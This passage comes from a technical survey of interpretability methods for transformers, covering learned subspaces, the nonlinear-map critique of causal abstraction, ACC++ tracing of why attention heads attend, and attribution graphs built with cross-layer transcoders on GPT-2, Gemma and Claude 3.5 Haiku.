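where $\hat{a}_n^{(s)}$ is block $s$ of the $n$-th rotated activation and $n^*$ is its nearest neighbour within that block. They begin with small blocks of equal size. During training, they merge any two blocks whose mutual information (how much one reveals about the other) stays above a threshold. In small networks with known groups, the procedure recovered them almost exactly.

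For GPT-2 small, Huang and Hahn used circuits that other researchers had already identified. Four tests concern indirect objects: the previous token in layer 4, the position of the repeated name in layers 6 and 8, and its identity in layer 8. The fifth concerns the starting year in the greater-than task. They patched one subspace at a time from a prompt that differed in the tested property, then measured how unequally the effects were distributed using the Gini coefficient. It is 0 when all subspaces have the same effect and approaches 1 when one subspace has all of it.

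Averaged over the five tests and three ways of adjusting for subspace size, neighbour distance minimisation scored 0.71. Clusters of sparse autoencoder features scored 0.56, principal components at most 0.38 and a random rotation 0.21. The best result, about 0.9, was for the previous token. At layer 8, where the inhibition heads operate, the feature clusters concentrated the effect better than neighbour distance minimisation when scores were not adjusted for size, both for position (0.73 against 0.63) and for identity (0.74 against 0.50). The method therefore finds real structure in GPT-2, but it separates information less cleanly at that layer.

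Huang and Hahn propose using these subspaces as the nodes of a new kind of circuit. Since the division of the space and the model's weights are the same for every prompt, one could use the weights to work out which subspaces each head reads from and writes to, and connect them across layers. The resulting circuit would hold for all inputs, and each node would be a variable whose value changes with the prompt. This remains a proposal, and it would still need experiments to show which of the possible connections carry information in practice.

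### What happens when the map may be nonlinear

DAS uses only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function to translate activations into variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that for any algorithm that solves a task and any network that also solves it, some invertible map aligns the two perfectly. Without a restriction on the map, the test therefore can't distinguish between these algorithms.

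The theorem also assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text, and that different inputs produce different activations in every layer. Every answer must be reachable from some activation in each layer, and the network must have enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps. Under these assumptions, the map can carry out the algorithm even if the network does not. In outline, the map identifies the prompt from the activation, computes the variable and stores the result in a few coordinates. After a swap, the coordinates form a combination that no real prompt produces, so the inverse map can send it to whichever activation gives the predicted answer.

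Sutter and colleagues then showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested the hypothesis about the repeated name's position on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using an invertible neural network in place of the rotation. The IIA reached 100% even for models with random weights, which cannot identify indirect objects. This result goes beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training, so its score could not be used to tell when the model learned the task.

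The IIA of linear maps, by contrast, rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end of training. In the network that compares pairs of objects, linear maps succeeded in the first layer and failed in the third, whereas nonlinear maps succeeded in all three. Restricting the maps to linear ones therefore gives a test that can fail, and its failures help show when in training and in which layers a variable is available. A linear swap also resembles how heads and MLP layers take input from the residual stream, which they first multiply by a matrix.

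Distributed alignment search (DAS) assumes that a variable occupies a linear subspace that can be exchanged without disturbing the rest of the representation. This is weaker than assuming one direction per feature. For example, if a variable's values lie on a circle, DAS can still transfer them by swapping the whole plane that contains the circle. The method fails if the subspace that holds the variable changes with the values of other variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, mention small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity as a direction and its position in a sequence as a magnitude, so no fixed subspace holds the symbol at a given position. They knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model.

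Restricting the map to be linear does not guarantee that it reflects the model's own computation either. The linear maps of Sutter and colleagues sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can also pass the test by joining two directions that the model never connects.

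Geiger, Harding and Icard defend causal abstraction by accepting the theorem and limiting what follows from it. They regard the theorem as a stronger version of an old philosophical argument that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. They keep the permissive definition of implementation, since even a contrived map gives real control over the network's output, but they deny that every implementation explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should predict what the network does on untested inputs, and a map that doesn't reflect how the network itself works is unlikely to do so. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would succeed on altered versions of a task.

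They also stress that the contrived maps are hard to find, but this is true of only one algorithm in the pair-comparison experiments. That algorithm stores the first object's identity, and even the nonlinear maps stayed near 50% for it. Sutter and colleagues found nearly perfect maps without much trouble for the other algorithms and for indirect objects.

The argument from new inputs has better support, some of it from the critics. Sutter and colleagues learned a nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, and the IIA was low. The same map had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary split between training and test prompts would not have revealed the failure. A subspace that really carries the position of the repeated name should work for any names.

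## Tracing what made an attention head attend where it did

Singular directions and learned subspaces show where in the residual stream a head might receive information, but not which components wrote there on a particular prompt, or whether that is why the head attended to "Mary". Franco and Crovella (2025) address both questions for each prompt and head in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. For a head that attends to a source token, they look for the smallest set of upstream components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head would not have attended there if those components had written nothing into that subspace. They call this attention-causal communication (ACC). A signal is what one of these components wrote into the subspace.

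The method needs one ordinary run of the model and no contrast prompt, patching or training. It uses the stored activations to calculate what the head's attention would have been without certain contributions. There are infinitely many possible subspaces, so Franco and Crovella consider only those spanned by singular directions of the head's QK matrix, which their earlier work found to give sparse attention scores. The softmax still prevents an exact division of the attention weight among components.

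### Relative attention

The original version of ACC avoids the softmax by using a linear substitute. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a short presentation of the same work, define relative attention as the score of the source token minus the average score of the others:

$$\tilde S_{ds} = S_{ds} - \frac{1}{d-1} \sum_{j \le d,\; j \ne s} S_{dj} .$$

Here $d$ is the position of the destination token, counting from 1, and therefore also the number of tokens it can attend to.

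A head that attended equally to all $d$ tokens would give each a weight of $1/d$. Whenever the real weight $A_{ds}$ is above $1/d$, relative attention is positive. This is because a weight above $1/d$ means that $e^{S_{ds}}$ exceeds the average of $e^{S_{dj}}$ over the other tokens. The exponential function curves upwards, so that average is at least as large as $e$ raised to the average of the other scores. $S_{ds}$ must therefore exceed the average of the other scores, which makes relative attention positive. It follows that if removing the chosen signals brings relative attention down to zero, the weight must have fallen to $1/d$ or less, and in this sense the signals provably cause the attention.

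Because relative attention is linear in the scores, it splits exactly along the singular directions:

$$\tilde S_{ds} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{64}} \sum_{k} \sigma_k \,(x_d^\top u_k)\; v_k^\top \Big( x_s - \frac{1}{d-1} \sum_{j \ne s} x_j \Big).$$

ACC adds up the terms from largest to smallest until their sum reaches the total. Because some terms are negative, the sum reaches the total before all the terms are used. The directions of the selected terms form the subspace. ACC then divides what lies in the subspace among the upstream components and selects components in the same way.

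The guarantee holds in only one direction, because a head can stop attending to a token long before the token's relative attention reaches zero. For example, if three source tokens have scores of 2, 10 and −10, the last two average 0, so the first token's relative attention is 2, but its attention weight is 0.0003. ACC keeps selecting contributions after the head has stopped attending to the token, so it ends up with more components and directions than it needs.

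### Using the real attention weight

*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) introduced ACC++, a new version of the method that uses the actual softmax weight instead of relative attention. ACC++ first lists all the candidate signals, one for each pairing of an upstream component with a singular direction. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has 119 upstream components and 64 directions, which make 7,616 candidates.

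ACC++ runs two separate searches over these candidates. One looks for signals at the destination token, which affect the query, and the other for signals at the source tokens, which affect the keys. If component $c$ wrote $o_c^d$ at the destination, its candidate signal for direction $k$ is

$$u_k u_k^\top o_c^{d} .$$

On the source side, the candidate is what the component wrote along $v_k$ at every source token $j$, $v_k v_k^\top o_c^{j}$, including tokens the head didn't attend to. We have to remove it from all of these tokens at once because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A component that adds 3 to the score of "Mary" has the same effect on attention as one that subtracts 3 from the score of every other token. A search confined to the "Mary" position would miss the second component.

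Let $c_{ij}$ be what candidate $i$ adds to the score of source token $j$. These contributions add up to the head's full set of scores, $S_d$. ACC++ ranks the candidates by integrated gradients, the method that EAP-IG uses for edges, but applies it to a single attention weight:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t) \Big( c_{is} - \sum_{j \le d} c_{ij}\, p_j(t) \Big)\, dt , \qquad p(t) = \mathrm{softmax}(t\, S_d).$$

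All the scores are zero at $t = 0$, so attention is uniform, and it reaches its real value at $t = 1$. The attributions of all the candidates therefore add up to $A_{ds} - 1/d$, the difference between the head's real attention to the token and uniform attention. Franco and colleagues approximate the integral with 64 steps.

The bracket subtracts the attention-weighted average of what the candidate adds to each token. Relative attention subtracts an unweighted average, so a token that the head ignores counts as much as the strongest competitor. This is a large part of why the older method's selections were noisy.

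ACC++ then removes candidates in order of attribution, recomputing the attention weight after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold $\tau$. It returns the removed candidates as the signals. The search always ends, because once every candidate is gone, the scores are all zero and the weight is $1/d$, which is below the threshold. It doesn't always find the smallest possible set, since the ranking stays fixed while the softmax changes with each removal. Franco and colleagues tried recomputing the ranking after every step but got worse circuits.

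### A worked example

Suppose a head has three source tokens, and three candidates contribute to their scores. Candidate A adds (3, 0, 0), B adds (1, 0, 0) and C adds (2, 2, 2). The scores are then 6, 2 and 2, so the head attends almost entirely to the first token.

| Removed | Remaining scores | Weight on first token | Relative attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6, 2, 2 | 0.965 | 4 |
| A | 3, 2, 2 | 0.576 | 1 |
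| A and B | 2, 2, 2 | 0.333 | 0 |
| C | 4, 0, 0 | 0.965 | 4 |

Candidate C makes up a third of the first token's score but has no effect on attention, so both methods discard it. A and B contribute 3 and 1 to relative attention. Their integrated gradients are 0.473 and 0.158, which sum to 0.631, the difference between 0.965 and 1/3. With a threshold of 0.6, ACC++ stops after removing A because the weight falls to 0.576. The linear method has to account for the whole relative attention of 4, so it selects both A and B.

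The shorter list is easier to interpret, but B also affects the attention weight. Removing B alone lowers the weight to 0.909, and removing it after A lowers the weight from 0.576 to 0.333. With a threshold of 0.5, ACC++ would have selected B as well. A signal's absence from the result means only that removing the selected signals was enough to bring attention below the threshold.

Removing candidates together can reveal components that substitute for each other, which corrupting them one at a time can miss. If A and B each added 5 to the first token's score and nothing else affected the scores, removing either one would still leave that token with an attention weight of 0.987. Noising one component at a time would therefore make both look unimportant, while ACC++ would remove them together and report both. This works for substitutes that feed the same head, but not when a different head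 could replace that head.

### Where the threshold comes from

Attention weights tend to be smaller when there are more tokens to share them. To put all the weights on one scale, Franco and colleagues multiplied each by $d$ and plotted the distribution over whole datasets. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, the curve bent at about 2.5, with most weights below it and a long tail of unusually large ones above. They therefore set

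$$\tau = \frac{2.5}{d}.$$

In the running example, the threshold is 0.18 because the final "to" is the fourteenth token. The name movers' average weight on "Mary" is 0.59, so ACC++ has to remove enough signals to lower it by about two thirds.

The bend describes how these models spread their attention on a few kinds of short prompt. There is no causal reason to say that a head giving a token 2.4 times the uniform weight is not attending to it. The rule also gives odd results very early and very late in a text. At the second token the threshold is 1.25, which no weight can exceed, so ACC++ never traces attention from that position. At the thousandth token it is 0.0025, so a head that gives a token 0.25% of its attention counts as attending to it. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the rule's effect in other settings is unclear, and used $1.5/d$ for experiments in several languages.

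The threshold also complicates comparisons with the original method. ACC removes signals until the weight is guaranteed to be at most $1/d$, whereas ACC++ stops at $2.5/d$. Some of the reduction in the number of signals presumably comes from this easier target rather than the better ranking. In the worked example, a threshold of 1/3 would have removed the difference between the methods.

### Folding in biases and rotary positions

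Splitting the score along singular directions requires a single matrix between the two token vectors. GPT-2's queries and keys also include biases, so the score is

$$\frac{(x_d^\top W_Q + b_Q^\top)(x_s^\top W_K + b_K^\top)^\top}{\sqrt{64}} .$$

The original ACC handled this by adding a constant 1 to every token vector, as Ahmad and colleagues do. ACC++ instead finds a vector in the residual stream that the query matrix turns into exactly $b_Q$. Such a vector exists whenever the 64 columns of $W_Q$ are independent. With $W_Q^{+}$ for the pseudoinverse, which satisfies $W_Q^{+} W_Q = I$, and similarly for the keys, let

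$$c_Q = (W_Q^{+})^\top b_Q, \qquad c_K = (W_K^{+})^\top b_K .$$

The score then becomes

$$\frac{(x_d + c_Q)^\top \, W_Q W_K^\top \, (x_s + c_K)}{\sqrt{64}} ,$$

and the ordinary QK matrix is back in the middle. The biases act like a constant extra component at each token.

Gemma 2 has no such biases but rotates its queries and keys according to position, a scheme known as rotary position embeddings. The score then depends on the distance between the two tokens. With $\mathcal{R}_d$ and $\mathcal{R}_s$ for the rotations, the score before scaling is

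$$\big(\mathcal{R}_d^\top W_Q^\top x_d\big)^\top \big(\mathcal{R}_s^\top W_K^\top x_s\big) .$$

The original ACC multiplied the weights and rotations together into a new QK matrix for each distance, with its own singular directions. ACC++ moves the rotations outwards and applies them to the token vectors, using

$$M_d = W_Q \mathcal{R}_d W_Q^{+}, \qquad M_s = (W_K^\top)^{+} \mathcal{R}_s^\top W_K^\top .$$

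Each pseudoinverse cancels against its matrix, so $x_d^\top M_d \, W_Q W_K^\top \, M_s x_s$ equals the score above. One decomposition per head is therefore enough for all distances. Pythia has both biases and rotations, and the two steps combine. The calculation is numerically safe as long as the matrices are not close to losing rank. Franco and colleagues checked this for every head in their three models.

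Interpreting the directions is more complicated in a rotary model, because $v_k$ is a direction among the rotated vectors. The corresponding direction in the residual stream is $M_s^\top v_k$, which changes with the token's position. Two signals with the same index $k$ at different positions may therefore lie along different directions of the stream.

### From one head to a graph

To trace a whole circuit, ACC++ starts at the output and finds the components that add directly to the logit of the right answer at the last position. If one of them is an attention head, such as 9.9 attending from "to" to "Mary", ACC++ runs both searches on that pair of tokens and draws an edge from each selected component to the head. Some of those components are attention heads with their own token pairs, so ACC++ repeats the procedure on them. It stops when it reaches components with no earlier attention to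 explain, or the first layer.

Tracing produces a separate graph for each prompt. It takes 5 to 10 seconds per prompt for GPT-2 small on ordinary processors and about a minute for Gemma 2 2B on one GPU.

Franco and colleagues repeated the earlier ACC experiments on indirect objects, the greater-than task and gender pronouns. The new graphs were smaller in every case, most of all in Gemma 2 2B, where the average fell from 7,086 edges to 215. Leaving out even a few more components at each head quickly shrinks the graph, because their inputs no longer need tracing. Most of the signals used only one singular direction. On a separate set of 3,000 indirect object prompts, the graphs for GPT-2 small contained an average of 224 of the 658,944 possible pairings of an edge with a singular direction, or about one in 2,900.

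Both versions overlap with the circuits found earlier by patching, and ACC++ does about as well as ACC despite its smaller graphs. In GPT-2 small, the nodes with the most incoming edges are heads 9.9, 8.6 and 9.6. All three are in Wang and colleagues' circuit, 9.9 and 9.6 as name movers and 8.6 as an inhibition head. Induction head 5.9 also appears, with nearly the same incoming signals whichever name comes first. The graphs also contain heads outside the 26 in that circuit, including 0.8, 0.9, 1.9 and 4.7.

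Part of the mismatch comes from Wang and colleagues' contrast prompts, which hid any component that only detects names. ACC++ uses no contrast prompt and includes anything that made the head attend. On the prompt "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", five MLP layers and head 0.8 write a signal at "Justin" that appears to mark it as a proper noun. A matching signal at the final "to" then raises the attention of name movers 9.9 and 10.0 to "Justin". The MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left out of their circuit, therefore have a specific role in helping the name movers find names.

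A different signal helps head 9.9 choose between the names. For "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads write a signal at "Kelly" that marks the second item of a pair. Inhibition head 8.6 attends to "Jack" from the final "to", where it writes the matching signal. Together, the two signals raise the score of "Kelly" in head 9.9's QK matrix. This fits the earlier evidence, from patching and singular directions, that the inhibition heads mainly transmit a position, although the signals differ when the names are in the other order. Wang and colleagues described head 8.6 as steering attention away from the repeated name, whereas here it steers attention towards the other name. Attention depends only on differences between scores, so both descriptions can be true of the same signal.

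### Removing and amplifying the signals

So far, the evidence for each edge is a calculation about one attention weight. To test whether the signals affect the models' behaviour, Franco and colleagues removed or amplified them while the models ran on indirect object prompts. Performance changed substantially in all three models, and doing the same to random signals had a much weaker effect.

The edited residual stream was almost identical to the original in direction and length, so it is unlikely that the model failed merely because the edit disrupted the stream as a whole. The result also shows how little of the stream determines where the name movers and their predecessors attend. However, editing many signals together doesn't establish that each of them matters, and the graphs contain many edges that nobody has tested alone.

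### Signals behind attention sinks

Many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text when nothing in the text is relevant to their function. Researchers call this an attention sink. It makes attention maps hard to interpret, because a large weight on the first token usually has nothing to do with that token's content.

Franco and Crovella found that particular signals, which they call control signals, cause this behaviour. In GPT-2 small, the control signals lie at the source tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, they also found some at the destination token, where they affect the head's query. The GPT-2 result fits with Ahmad and colleagues' finding that a singular direction in head 9.6 responds mainly to the first token. Franco and Crovella describe a surprising degree of coordination across the model's heads.

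Control signals also matter for indirect objects. In a head with a sink, "Mary" may compete for attention mainly with the first token rather than with "John". A component could then increase attention to "Mary" just by weakening the sink. ACC++ would correctly count this component as a cause, even though it carries no information about which name to choose.

### Describing signals in words

A graph with hundreds of signals is of limited use unless we know what the signals represent. Franco and colleagues automated this step for the signals from 100 indirect object prompts. For each signal, they searched 10,000 ordinary documents for the pairs of tokens on which it was strongest. They gave these examples to a language model, which wrote a short description of the signal. They then gave a second language model, Gemma 3 27B, 20 of the strongest examples mixed with 20 random ones, and it judged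 which fitted the description.

For the signal from head 8.6 to head 9.9 in the "Jack and Kelly" prompt, the strongest examples the search found include the 2 in "IRS-1 and IRS-2", from a biochemistry text, and the Y that follows X in computer code. The signal was described as "the second element in a parallel pair or sequence". None of these examples involves names or giving, so the model probably reuses a general signal for this task.

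Franco and colleagues count a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for the strongest examples than for the random ones, after correcting for the large number of tests.

| Model | Signals | Interpretable | Median accuracy of judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 63% | 0.70 |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 50% | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22,223 | 31% | 0.60 |

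Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Earlier work reported a median accuracy of 0.76 for the features of sparse autoencoders, which researchers train specifically to separate features from one another. The signals come close to that median in GPT-2 small without any such training.

By this test, many signals have a consistent pattern, but the descriptions are often loose. In GPT-2 small, the median precision and recall imply that the judge typically accepts about 17 of the 20 strongest examples and also 8 of the 20 random ones. In Gemma 2 2B the figures are about 16 and 12, so a typical description fits more than half of random pairs. The model that wrote the descriptions also rarely withheld bad ones. It was told to give no description unless it was more than 90% certain, but it declined for fewer than 1% of signals, while between 37 and 69% of signals failed the test.

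Some signals may fail because the search ranks pairs of tokens by how directly the signal supports attention between them. A signal that works by lowering the scores of competing tokens may have no strong pair of its own, even if ACC++ correctly identified it as a cause. Franco and colleagues expect this to bias the descriptions towards simple features of words and grammar. The two models with lower shares are also the ones with rotary positions, where the same singular direction can correspond to different directions in the stream. It is unknown whether this contributes to the difference.

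The labels in the detailed traces, such as "proper noun", come from Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model that Franco and colleagues used for only a few selected circuits. The 63% figure therefore doesn't measure how reliable those labels are. The labels are best treated as hypotheses that someone could test by changing the signal and checking for the predicted effect.

### What the edges leave out

An edge in these graphs means that the head would not have attended as it did without the signal. The model's answer might still have been the same, because the head could have copied similar content from another token, or later components could have made up for the loss. The calculation for each head also uses stored activations from the original run, so a path of three edges combines three separate results about attention, and no step in the tracing tests the path as a whole.

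Every edge into a head also ends at its query or its key, so the graph shows why the head attended to a token but not where the information it copied came from. ACC++ uses content only at the start, when it measures what each component's output adds to the logit, and later, when it builds the signals from what each head wrote. It never traces a head's output back through the OV matrix to the components that supplied the content.

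For the indirect object task, this leaves out a central step. Path patching showed that the duplicate token and induction heads pass the position of the repeated name to the inhibition heads through the inhibition heads' values. ACC++ can find what made head 8.6 attend to the second "Jack" and what head 8.6 then sent to head 9.9, but it has no edge for how head 8.6 received the position. The earlier heads may still appear in the graph, because what they write at "Jack" can also affect the inhibition heads' keys, but their edges would then represent this effect on the keys, not the position passed through the values.

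In principle, the missing edges are easier to calculate than the ones ACC++ already finds. Suppose that a head wrote a signal along direction $u$. With its attention weights held fixed, the signal's size splits exactly among the source tokens and upstream components, apart from constant biases:

$$u^\top h_d = \sum_{s \le d} A_{ds} \sum_c u^\top W_O W_V \, o_c^{s} .$$

The largest terms would show which components supplied the content, with no need for a softmax or a threshold on attention.

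MLP layers are harder to trace through because their neurons are nonlinear, so the formula above doesn't help. ACC++ can identify an MLP layer as the source of a signal, but it doesn't trace what the layer responded to, and the trace stops there. The total of 10,296 possible edges in GPT-2 small counts only edges from heads and MLP layers to later attention heads.

One of Franco and colleagues' examples shows how much this can leave unexplained. They gave Gemma 2 2B the sentence "Mary gave me a book and a card", followed by its French translation up to the final "une". The model correctly continued with "carte", the French for "card". Two heads, 18.6 and 19.1, attend from "une" back to the English "card" and together supply 19% of the traced contributions to the logit of "carte". Four MLP layers supply 67%, and the trace doesn't show what made them do so.

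The same example shows that the result of a trace depends on where it starts. MLP layer 24 makes the largest single contribution to the logit of "carte", 6.23, but it adds 8.36 to that of "lettre", the model's second choice, so on balance it favours the wrong word. In a trace that starts from the logit of "carte", the layer appears to support the right answer. Starting from the logit difference between the two words would show that the layer works against choosing "carte" over "lettre", and would give more prominence to the two heads that read the English word.

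## Tracing circuits through learned features

ACC++ stops tracing at the MLP layers. To continue the trace through them, researchers train a second network that imitates these layers with units that are easier to interpret, then trace the circuit through those units.

### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

Much of this work builds on the sparse autoencoder, which encodes an activation $h$ as a much longer vector $z$ and then reconstructs the activation from it:

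$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$ plus a penalty that keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry of $z$ is a learned feature, and the corresponding column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's direction. Yin, Wei and colleagues note in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) that these features tend to respond to a single concept, such as sport or a particular emotion, whereas a neuron often responds to several.

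A sparse autoencoder describes an activation at one place in the model but not how the next layer transforms it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that this makes circuits hard to trace through MLP layers, because a feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The effect of one feature on another across such a layer therefore depends on the state of all those neurons on the prompt.

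Circuits can be traced through an MLP layer using a transcoder, which takes the layer's input and predicts its output. The transcoder has a wider hidden layer than the MLP, but few of its units are active at once. Each active unit, or feature, adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation to the predicted output.

### The cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a version at Anthropic in which a feature can write to many layers. A feature in layer $\ell$ reads the residual stream $x^\ell$ at that layer and contributes to the predicted MLP output of that layer and every later one:

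$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. With $y^\ell$ for the true MLP output, training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat y^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\big),$$

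where $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants and $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ is one long vector made by joining everything that feature $i$ writes to all layers.

A cross-layer transcoder shortens the circuit because its features write to several layers, and models often strengthen the same information layer after layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in layer 1.

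Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had an average of 88 active features per token, and the largest for Haiku had 235.

### Building an attribution graph

Replacing every MLP layer's output with the transcoder's prediction gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. The original answered all of these prompts correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure. Small errors in early layers grow as later layers build on them.

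Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. At every layer and token position, they add a constant equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. They also fix the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the original output, but it would do so no matter how poor the transcoder was, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

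The attribution graph for the prompt has nodes for the active features, the token embeddings, the error corrections and the likeliest output tokens. With attention and normalisation fixed, the only nonlinearity left is each feature's threshold, so the input to a feature $t$ is an exact sum over earlier nodes:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}, \qquad A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} .$$

The weight $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum over all linear paths from the output of $s$ to the input of $t$. A path can run directly along the residual stream or pass through the OV matrices of one or more heads, each scaled by that head's fixed attention weight. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the transcoder explains them.

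Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. If $P$ is the resulting matrix, then

$$P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

gives the total strength of all paths between any two nodes. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and all but one in 500 edges. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

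Tracing through the MLP layers can reveal calculations that a graph of attention signals would miss. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path in its graph handles the final digits and others handle the approximate size of the sum. The final-digit path includes features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which promote answers ending in 5. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to itself but kept the tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91, so this account of the calculation is incomplete.

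### Checking the graph against the original model

An edge describes the local replacement model, so researchers have to test it in the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features that promote naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses Texas.

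When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give an answer that was not a capital. They traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find California features. Suppressing the Texas features in the original prompt and activating the California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the Texas features influence the answer as an intermediate step, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California.

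However, some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is automatic. Ameisen and colleagues change what a feature writes over a range of layers, then hold the MLP outputs in that range at the altered values and keep the attention weights fixed. Within the range, the direct effect of one feature on another must match the graph, because both come from the same linear calculation. Only effects after this range, including those on the answer, can contradict the graph. The researchers also choose the range with the largest effect, and often have to push features to negative values because setting them to zero changes too little.

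Their broader tests give more reason for caution. They ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence the graph predicted and the effect on later features. They also perturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but they diverged substantially over further layers. Short paths in a graph therefore deserve more confidence than long ones.

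### What frozen attention leaves out

A graph built with fixed attention weights doesn't show why a head attends to a particular token, which is the question ACC++ answers. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted "Sally" because information came from the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that a head attended to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. In the indirect object task, such a graph could show a name mover head copying "Mary" but not how the inhibition heads changed that head's query.

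Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published in July 2025, fill this gap by splitting attention scores into pairs of features. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer, so that every token vector is a sum of feature directions $v_i$ with activations $z_i$, plus a bias and an error. Apart from the usual scaling, the score becomes

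$$\sum_i \sum_j z_i^d\, z_j^s \; v_i^\top W_Q W_K^\top v_j \; + \; \text{terms with biases and errors}.$$

Each term pairs a feature at the destination token with one at the source token. The terms add up exactly to the score, and Kamath and colleagues list them by size. ACC++ uses the same bilinear formula but divides the residual stream by upstream component and singular direction rather than by learned feature.

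They also need to know which heads carried the information along each edge of the graph. Between distant layers, the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially, so they allow edges only between adjacent layers. A single head's share of the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is then

$$a_s\, a_t \, \big(v_t^\top W_O W_V v_s\big)\, A_{ds} ,$$

where $A_{ds}$ is the head's attention weight. This has a cost. The graph now uses autoencoder features instead of transcoder features, so effects through the MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt at hand.

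For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the pairs show heads attending to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from the keys of 3 to 10% of the model's heads, without changing what the heads copied. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. In a similar prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", features for "Mary" at the destination matched features for "the token after Mary" at the source. Features for names of aunts and uncles also matched each other, so the head used at least two independent pairs of directions at once.

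The method also revealed a mechanism the researchers hadn't expected. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model seemed to answer without recalling the banana's colour and comparing it with the one in the question. One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

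The method explains attention scores but not attention weights. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of competing tokens, but they have no automatic way to find the important ones, whereas ACC++ includes the competition in its calculation. The number of feature pairs is also a difficulty, since a single head's score has 10,000 pairs if 100 features are active at each of two tokens.

### Two traces of the Dallas prompt

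Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to trace the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, which also answers "Austin". Signals first connect "state" with "containing", and then "containing" with "Dallas". Head 16.3 connects "capital" with the final "is". MLP layer 17 then writes a signal at "is" that directs head 18.5 toward geographic associations. The head attends to "Dallas" and moves information about Austin to the final position, where two later MLP layers and head 22.0 reinforce the answer.

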